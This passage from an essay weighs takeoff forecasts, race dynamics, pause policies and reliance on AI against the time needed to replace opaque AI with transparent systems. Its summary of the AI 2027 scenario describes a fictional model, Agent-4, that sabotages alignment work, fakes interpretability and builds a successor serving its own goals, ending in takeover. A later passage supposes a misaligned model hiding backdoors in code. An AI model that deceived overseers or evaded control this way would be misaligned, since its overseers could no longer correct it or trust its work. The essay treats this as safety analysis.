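Faster research can lengthen the exposure from 6 months to at most 12, and the first doubling of the pace accounts for half of that increase. A fairly modest acceleration therefore adds much of the extra exposure time, but a much smaller share of the extra risk if the hazard depends on how far AI advances rather than on elapsed time. The invented hazards used earlier were 5 per cent a year for opaque systems and 1 per cent for the alternative. At those rates, moving from today's pace to the tenfold one increases the risk added by lock-in from 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points. If those hazards instead apply to every 12 months' worth of progress at today's pace, the added risk at the tenfold pace is 28.7 points.

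Networks also keep improving while people install the transparent replacements, which only match the networks that existed on the rebuild date. If installation takes a year, the newest networks will by then be 12 months ahead at today's pace of progress. At the tenfold pace, they will be ahead by the equivalent of 120 months of progress at today's pace. An army might then refuse to switch, unless AI had kept rebuilding new networks in transparent form as fast as they improved.

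AI can probably shorten the 12 months by writing tests and planning installations. If half of that time shrinks in proportion to research time, the exposure is six months at any pace, though at the tenfold pace those six months bring 60 months' worth of progress. Human checking is probably part of the half that doesn't shrink. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an Ars Technica report of a study in which coding agents wrote more code without producing more finished software, because people still had to review it. Competition and reliance on the old systems can slow replacement further.

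### Three stages of a takeoff

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides progress toward superintelligence into three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. The model starts from METR's measurements of how long a programming task AI can complete, based on the time the task takes people. It extrapolates the trend, then adjusts for AI's contribution to research and for possible slowdowns in the supply of chips, money and workers. The stage ends with an automated coder, which could replace a leading project's entire coding staff. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) adds a second way to date this milestone, based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. It extrapolates the speed-up minus one, because a speed-up of one means no change.

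The second stage automates research taste, the model's term for the ability to choose promising directions, pick the right experiments and learn from the results. An automated coder lets a project run its experiments sooner, but someone still has to decide which ones are worth running. This stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human researchers unnecessary.

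In the third stage, AI improves itself, and whether it does so explosively depends on two opposing trends. Ideas get harder to find, so each further improvement takes more research, but better research taste gets more out of every experiment. If the gains from taste outweigh the growing difficulty, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, and AI could go from superhuman researcher to superintelligence in months. If they don't, the explosion ends and further progress has to wait for more computing power. Faster coding helps less and less by this point because the project runs short of chips for its experiments. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30 per cent chance that getting from automated coder to superintelligence would take under a year, and a 60 per cent chance of under three years.

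The model does not cover transparent AI, but its stages suggest when the rebuilding might happen. Writing and proving code is mostly first-stage work. Extraction looks more like second-stage work, because it requires judging what a network's parts do and what an explanation has missed. An AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything comes in the third stage and would presumably be dangerous. If the third stage takes months, the rebuilding has a head start of months at most, which is too short for a 12-month replacement.

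### Progress without more chips

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has examined whether the third stage could run on better software alone, with a fixed stock of chips. Its analyses turn on a number, r: how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose AI does the research, so that doubling the efficiency of the software also doubles the rate of research. Each doubling then takes

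2^(1/r) / 2

times as long as the one before. With r at 1.2, that is 0.89, so the doublings come faster and faster. With r at 0.7, it is 1.35, and progress slows down. A fairly small difference in r, which is hard to measure, therefore separates an explosion from a fizzle.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) estimated a roughly 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. Even the first outcome would make the example's fixed 12 months a serious problem, because at three times today's pace the exposure would be ten months. Davidson and Houlden rely mainly on how fast software has become more efficient in the past, whereas the AI Futures Project prefers to estimate research taste directly.

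That past record may overstate software's contribution. Some algorithms help a great deal in large training runs and hardly at all in small ones, so some of the apparent gains from better software came from the growth in computing power that made those algorithms useful. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. Davidson accepts that this counts against such an explosion, but thinks the effect is small if companies measure their algorithms every few months, because their computing power grows only modestly between measurements. He is guessing at how companies measure progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

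In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. According to Anthropic's data, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, including some that were the best in the world, and outsiders had usually guessed too high. If so, progress depends mainly on research, which AI can automate, rather than on building data centres, which takes years, and this would make a fast takeoff more likely.

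But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true, because a company may need relatively little computing power for the final training run but a great deal for the experiments that taught it how to train. A shortage of chips for experiments could slow rebuilding as well as capability research. Extraction researchers would have to compete for the same chips, and during a race a company would probably give its best ones to capability research.

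No one has a good measure of takeoff speed. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later training that makes it useful. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Yet tests of what the models can do showed no comparable acceleration, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Capability can also improve while loss barely changes. Radar Digital reports from Kaplan's data that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, because later training improved them.

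### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the most influential estimate of the present pace. METR had unusual access to the company and judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it said anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

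In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4 per cent chance by November. They now all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

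Their median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027 among the AI Futures Model runs that matched the 1.7 figure. A straight-line extrapolation of research taste gave July or September, and other simple extrapolations ranged from July 2027 to mid-2028. The simplest of these don't allow for AI speeding up research any further, so their dates might be too late. Some also rely on employees' own reports of how much AI helps them, which might make the dates too early.

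The same group has moved its forecast by more than a year in both directions. Its December 2025 model put fully automated coding three to five years later than the model behind its *AI 2027* scenario had. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75. Then, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. Frequent revision is honest, but anyone planning a replacement that takes years can't use a forecast that may move by a year before the work is half done. Other forecasters have mostly underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results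 and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people have read too much into METR's findings. Anthropic's researchers reported in informal polls that AI made them up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold gain would mean the company would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than give up its best AI, which he does not find credible. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that keeping the latest AI rather than going back to GPT-5.2 was worth 40 per cent of the team's staff. That implies a gain of only about 1.3 times, not counting whatever GPT-5.2 had already contributed. He also suspects that Anthropic gave its researchers more chips for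 experiments than the estimates assume. Doubling the growth of that supply alone could make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

Another possibility is that Anthropic's acceleration happened once and won't build on itself. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress on a public index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and that Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same gain later. If so, research has settled at about twice its old pace, and an exposure like the one in the example would last nine months and contain 18 months' worth of progress, which is much less alarming than 114 months' worth.

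Tadepalli's most important objection for lock-in is that METR measured the automation of AI research, not what comes after it. A superhuman AI researcher might still lack the data it needs to master other work. This could greatly help rebuilding, because the world would have AI that was excellent at studying neural networks but mediocre at running an army or a laboratory, and it might stay that way for years. But an AI with superhuman skill at software might do enormous damage before it was good at anything else.

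In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at under 50 per cent, "but not so far under". Even on that more cautious estimate, waiting until the rebuild date to begin a 12-month replacement might be too late.

### If AI remains a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that faster AI research does not directly speed up change in the wider world. They distinguish three stages: inventing AI methods, developing products, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limits. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too, and to spread most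 slowly where mistakes can kill, because those uses require the most evidence of safety.

They also doubt that intelligence turns easily into power. Even a brilliant AI might be unable to do much harm if people limit its access, audit its work and can shut it off. Ordinary safety engineering could then contain the danger without proof that the AI has good goals. On this view, the danger date is far away, and people would have time to replace opaque systems one industry at a time.

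In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor responded to the objection that AI was already spreading at record speed. They replied that many people had tried ChatGPT but few used it deeply. Fewer than 1 per cent of free users had been using its reasoning models on a given day, long after those models came out. A later essay they wrote with members of the AI Futures Project, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), narrowed the dispute. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until a strong form of AGI arrived, that this AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread soon, and that alignment was unsolved.

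Slow adoption is much less reassuring if the danger comes from inside AI companies. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in OpenAI's own tests, and no hospital or bank had to adopt them first. A company can use a new model for its research on the day it finishes training. If a catastrophe would start there, slow adoption wouldn't delay the danger date, but it would delay the replacement of opaque AI in every other dangerous use. So Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that hospitals and power grids will adopt AI slowly, and the exposure could still get longer.

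Their case is stronger if a catastrophe requires AI to have wide control over physical things. The time adoption takes would then delay both the danger and the replacement, as in the half-speed row of the table, where the exposure disappears.

### Which work has to start early

How people should prepare depends on the pace they expect. In the example, one team could do six months of research toward rebuilding now, cutting the remaining research from 24 months to 18. Another could write specifications and build test sites for the replacement, cutting the fixed 12 months to 6. At today's pace, either team's work removes the exposure completely. At the tenfold pace, the research shortens the exposure by only 0.6 months, to 10.8, because AI would have done that work in under three weeks. The preparation shortens it by the full six months, to 5.4.

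Preparing too early has its own costs, however. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) discussed why an hour's work is worth more at some times than others. Nearsightedness is a reason to wait, because people working long before a danger can't see clearly what it will look like and may solve the wrong problem. Setting a field's course is better done early, since a small change in direction has longer to take effect. Learning skills and recruiting people are also better done early, because they make all the later work more productive. Ord advised concentrating on these kinds of work over the following decade and leaving more of the direct work for later. That decade has ended, and if the short forecasts are right, the direct work should be done now.

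His warning about nearsightedness still applies to replacement. Nobody knows whether the transparent alternative will be proved software, a sparse network or something no one has thought of, so equipment built for one of them could turn out to be useless. A list of the places where opaque systems could cause a catastrophe and a statement of what a reactor's controller must never do would be useful in every case.

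Ord's remaining consideration is serial depth, meaning that some work consists of steps that must be done in order, however many people are available. In a toy model from Nate Soares's *A note about differential technological development* (2022), aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be divided among many people and finished in five years. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it completes all the divisible work. Soares thinks a large staff could divide up the work of studying an AI's mind, but that finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is probably serial.

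AI could change this by thinking faster, which matters more here than running more copies. If AI thought ten times faster than a person and never had to wait for an experiment, it could finish one of the 25-year problems in two and a half years. Rebuilding probably includes some work that thousands of agents could do at the same time, such as labeling neurons, and some that may need one idea after another, such as developing a new theory of what counts as a complete explanation. But an AI good enough to find the right concepts might arrive only just before the danger.

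In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) consider more broadly which problems people can leave to later AI. They think AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, so governments would face one hard-to-reverse decision after another with very little time for each. Some problems can wait because AI will be much better at solving them and nothing irreversible will happen first, but others will arrive before AI can help or can only be influenced early. MacAskill and Moorhouse include AI-enabled dictatorship among the dangers. Once a small group has seized power, it may not let anyone else use AI to remove it.

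By this test, people can leave much of the extraction research to AI if they survive long enough to use the result. They have to secure the data centres for that research themselves, because the security must be in place before the research starts. They also need to decide in advance who may order the replacement of a dangerous system, because a government that starts arguing about this on the rebuild date will use up the time it needs for the replacement.

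Writing specifications is harder to classify. AI is getting better at it, but people still have to decide what they want from a system, and they can start before anyone knows how to build a replacement for opaque AI.

Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody has enough evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world, and that people working on the problem should plan as a group and do a mix of work suited to different dates. If the example's two paces are equally likely, six months of research on rebuilding shortens the exposure by 3.3 months on average, while six months saved in replacement shortens it by 6. Research could still be the better choice if it cost less than about half as much as faster replacement. Some people should also do the slow theoretical work that is useful only if transformative AI is another twenty years away, since preparing only for 2027 would neglect it.

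## How racing and reliance delay replacement

A company that could build a transparent alternative might still keep its opaque system. Switching could let a rival overtake it, and its products and staff might depend too heavily on the old system to change quickly. Both problems can delay replacement, perhaps by years.

### Why competitors skimp on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and µ, and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival.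 If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and that all n teams choose the same safety level. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting an equally careful rival win. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its choice, the gain and the loss are equal:

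se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

If that exceeds 1, every team chooses complete safety. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, s is 0.4 and the probability of disaster is 60 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens if each team knows its own capability, and if everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
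|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More rivals, more enmity and more information each make a disaster more likely in this model. When every team knows how capable all the teams are, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead takes so few precautions that it causes a disaster nine times in ten. If it didn't know how close its rival was, it would have less reason to skip precautions.

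Extra teams can reduce the danger instead of increasing it if teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a lot (µ is high). Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With µ at 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the probability of disaster is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five. Full information can also be safer than private information if capability matters little and enmity is low.

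The result about information seems to count against proposals like Plan A, which would make developers publish more. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can prevent teams from building the trust they need for an agreement, which could let them stop racing. The model also leaves out governments that could enforce an agreement, and each team chooses only once, so none can learn about safety as it goes.

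The parameter µ is the most useful part of the model for understanding lock-in. A transparent design is a precaution that slows development and currently requires a great deal of computing power, so a developer gains a lot by doing without it. Research that reduced these disadvantages would work like an increase in µ, which lowers the risk in every version of the model. Armstrong and colleagues similarly recommend favouring lines of research in which taking risks brings little advantage.

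### A two-month lead and a five-month switch

Suppose a developer is two months ahead of its nearest rival and needs five months to switch to a transparent design, during which its AI doesn't improve. It finishes the switch three months behind. The rival's opaque system is now the most capable in the world, and that system determines the risk.

The example becomes worse if the rival is also less careful. Take the earlier case of a single risky launch, which ends in catastrophe 20 per cent of the time if the leader's system is opaque and 5 per cent if it is transparent. If the rival's launch would carry a 30 per cent risk, a leader that switches and is overtaken has raised the risk by 10 points. It can't be sure of being overtaken, however, since the rival might run into trouble or a government might slow it down. If p is the leader's chance of still launching first, the risk after switching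 is

5p + 30(1 − p) per cent,

which is below 20 per cent whenever p is above 0.4. So a leader that cares about the world's risk should sometimes switch even when it will probably lose the race. A leader that cares mainly about winning won't.

Changes in how long the switch takes matter most when that time is close to the developer's lead. Cutting the switch from ten months to five would still leave the developer behind, but cutting it from five months to under two would let the developer switch and stay ahead.

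### An older model and a safer successor

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo and co-authors, describes this decision from inside OpenBrain, a fictional American company. By September 2027, 300,000 copies of its newest model, Agent-4, are making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Its reasoning takes the form of long lists of numbers that neither people nor the older Agent-3 can read. Then the safety team notices that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some alignment tasks, as though it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity also keep detecting thoughts about deception and takeover.

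The team asks the company to suspend Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a new, transparent and trustworthy system, even if it is less capable. The company's leaders are interested, but all the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent, a Chinese rival, is two months behind. The scenario then splits into two endings.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain makes some superficial fixes and carries on. Agent-4 works out how its own mind functions and rewrites much of it in readable code, producing Agent-5, which is partly a neural network and partly a conventional program. This is a kind of rebuilding, and it makes the AI faster and more capable. But Agent-4 has designed its successor to make the world safe for Agent-4. People can read all the code but can't understand it, and a fake interpretability tool makes the system's thoughts look harmless. China, now three months behind, offers large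 concessions in return for a pause, but OpenBrain persuades the president to refuse because America is winning. By 2030 the AI has killed almost everyone.

In the slowdown ending, a committee of company leaders and officials votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the model down. They then train Safer-1, which has to reason in English. It is still misaligned, but people can see when it is plotting. Safer-1 speeds up AI research twentyfold, compared with seventyfold for Agent-4, and OpenBrain loses its lead by switching. The president restores the lead by merging the trailing American companies into OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. In the extra time this gives them, researchers use what they can read in the models' reasoning to train Safer-2, which is transparent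 and aligned.

The two endings differ less in technology than in whether OpenBrain gets help with the switch. It could not have switched alone, but the government made the switch feasible by giving it five times DeepCent's computing power. The merger is also what Armstrong and colleagues would suggest, since it reduces the number of teams. But OpenBrain's switch doesn't replace DeepCent's opaque system. DeepCent suspects that its model is misaligned but still can't slow down, so it adopts an alignment method that its staff merely hope will work.

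The transparency doesn't last in the better ending, the slowdown, either. Safer-3 is no longer quite transparent. Safer-4 is superintelligent, and the human researchers can't keep up with it and depend largely on tests that AI wrote. All of these systems remain neural networks. The scenario is a set of informed guesses, and the slowdown ending is not meant as a recommendation. The scenario is good evidence of how people who have studied the race expect the argument inside a company to go, but weak evidence of how the technology would behave.

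### Promises to pause

Anthropic has since rewritten its safety policy for similar reasons. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 it replaced this with a commitment that depends on what its competitors do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

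In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that the evidence of danger was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models exist by the time such a trial ends. The second reason was a political climate hostile to regulation. The third was that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. The research organisation RAND had said that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

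Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. If it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, Anthropic will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. Otherwise, if a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

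Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the most dangerous situation in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The first promise closely resembles the leader's behaviour in that model, where the leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. That leaves the company free to pause when it should, but a rival deciding whether to slow down can't rely on it to do so.

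The reasons are plausible, but they also suit a company with a lot to lose. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive says it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". By June, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion and it had filed confidentially to go public, according to the newspaper Dawn. The old promise may also have been weaker than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the change, notes that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

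In June, Anthropic extended the argument to pauses in general. Its essay *When AI Builds Itself* warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Quartz (2026) reported that the company argued a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads. The company wanted several leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another.

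One reply is that this reasoning counts only how a pause would affect which companies lead the race. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* argues that a pause could also change what governments do. It cites the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency, who called for a German AI safety institute in reaction to Claude Mythos Preview. A leading company that gave up billions in revenue because it considered its product too dangerous would probably be more persuasive than another warning. But calling for an institute is much easier than making rivals slow down, so this example doesn't show that a pause would allow enough time for a switch.

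Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might also prevent companies from stopping together. A government could remove that obstacle. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes a July statement in which employees asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary.

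### What the United States and China agreed

The two governments have begun talking about AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported on a summit in September 2026, and the presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed never to launch a major military operation without a human involved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work.

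Even if both countries keep to the agreement, it would do little about opaque systems, because it doesn't require either army to use systems that people can inspect. An officer who has to approve a strike can refuse, which is valuable. But if a neural network recommends the strike and nobody can tell why, the officer has to either trust the recommendation or ignore it, and in a fast-moving battle ignoring it may seem riskier.

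It also does not slow the race. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts Xi's call for human control with Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He also thought China was probably many years behind in making its own chips. If he is right about the chips, the United States may have more time for a switch than the two months in the example, though he did not draw that conclusion.

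### How people come to depend on opaque AI

A developer with no rivals could still find it hard to switch if it relied heavily on its current AI. The best figures on reliance come from Anthropic. Claude now accounts for more than 80 per cent of contributions to the company's code, according to Quartz. In an internal survey of 130 employees, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that the typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier.

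A rough calculation shows how fast dependence can build up at such rates. Suppose a company's engineers write one unit of code a year for ten years, then start using AI and produce eight units a year for two years, with AI writing 80 per cent of the new code. AI has then written 12.8 of the company's 26 units, or about half. Rewriting that half by hand at the old pace would take the engineers nearly 13 years.

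A company that removes an AI may not have to replace the code it wrote, because that code is ordinary software and keeps working without the AI. But the company loses the system that understood the code well enough to repair and extend it. It also has to decide whether to trust the code, since a misaligned model might have hidden a backdoor in it. For a developer that suspects its own AI, as OpenBrain does, replacing the AI includes checking the code it wrote.

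Withdrawing an AI system also slows the work that produces its successor. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. With that speedup, a company that stopped using AI would fall to about 59 per cent of its former pace. If its rival kept up the original pace, the company would lose a two-month lead in just under five months, even if the switch took none of its researchers' time.

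People can lose skills much faster than they acquire them. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4 per cent before the centres adopted AI to 22.4 per cent afterwards. This was an observational study, so something besides lost skill may explain part of the fall. If doctors did lose skill, a hospital that stops using opaque AI while it waits for a transparent replacement can't expect them to perform as well as they did before. Recruits who trained with AI from the beginning may never have learned to work without it.

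Dependence on an opaque model is harder to see when the model is built into a product. For example, a hospital's records system might use a language model to summarise each patient's notes. The billing software reads the summaries, a second program uses them to order tests, and nurses have learned which phrases mean that a patient needs attention. A replacement that wrote equally accurate summaries in a different style could disrupt all three. Typewriter keyboard layouts were similarly hard to replace because typists were hard to retrain, even though the machines were easy to refit. The hospital may not know that one of its suppliers uses an opaque model.

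Reliance also reinforces the race. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, officials who refuse to use Agent-5 lose out to rivals who do, and those who use it come to feel they couldn't work without it. By the time there is strong evidence against the system, the people who would have to order its replacement already ask it for advice every day.

### How long a switch takes

Ordinary software gives some idea of how long replacement can take. The developers of the programming language Python released version 3 in December 2008, knowing that it would not run many programs written for version 2. They planned to end support for version 2 in 2015, but postponed this until January 2020 because so many people still used it. The switch took more than eleven years, even though the new version was free, closely resembled the old one and came with a tool that did part of the conversion automatically.

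Most users had little reason to hurry because version 2 put nobody in danger. An emergency would speed up replacement, but hurrying can cause accidents. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved about five million customers to a new computer system over a weekend. Up to 1.9 million of them lost online access to their accounts, and the bank took until December to return to normal. Replacing the software that controls a power grid just as hastily could cause the sort of disaster that the replacement was supposed to prevent.

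Replacing one neural network with another is usually much easier than either of these. Many products send text to a model over the internet and get text back, so a company can sometimes change supplier by editing a few lines of code and testing the results. The new model runs on similar chips, and the staff already know how to use it. If companies are slow to make even this kind of change, they will probably be slower to switch to a different paradigm.

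The length of the delay depends on the transparent alternative. A sparse network could take the same inputs and give the same kind of output as a dense one, so products built around the dense network might hardly need to change. Safer-1 is also an easy case, because it reuses the early training of an older model. Proved software is the hardest to switch to, because someone has to specify what the old network was supposed to do, including behavior that users depend on but never wrote down.

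### When AI does the switching

The figures on Anthropic's reliance on AI also support a more hopeful view. If an engineer with AI can produce eight times as much code, a company can rewrite old software much faster than Python's users could. Axiom's and Microsoft's agents have already shown that AI can also do much of the proof-writing. AI can read code that no employee understands, and compare an old system's output with a new one's on millions of cases before anyone switches over.

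This weakens the argument from reliance more than the one from racing. Although human review would limit the gain, AI could cut the rewriting from years to months, and perhaps shorten the developer's five-month switch to less than its two-month lead. But the rival would have the same help and could use it to build stronger opaque systems instead.

AI also makes it cheaper to install opaque systems. Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous uses of opaque AI, and each month companies add 20 and replace 50. The total then falls by 30 a month.

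| Situation | Added per month | Replaced per month | Months until none remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI's help | 20 | 50 | 33 |
| AI makes both four times faster | 80 | 200 | 8 |
| AI makes adding four times faster but replacing only twice as fast | 80 | 100 | 50 |
| The same, with no new installations | 0 | 100 | 10 |

In the third case, AI doubles the speed of replacement, but the job still takes longer than it would have without AI. This case is realistic if a company can install a model in a day but needs an inspector's approval to remove one from a power station. Banning new installations cuts the time from 50 months to 10 without making any single replacement faster. No company has much reason to stop installing alone, since its competitors would keep installing the better product. A government would probably have to impose the ban on all of them.
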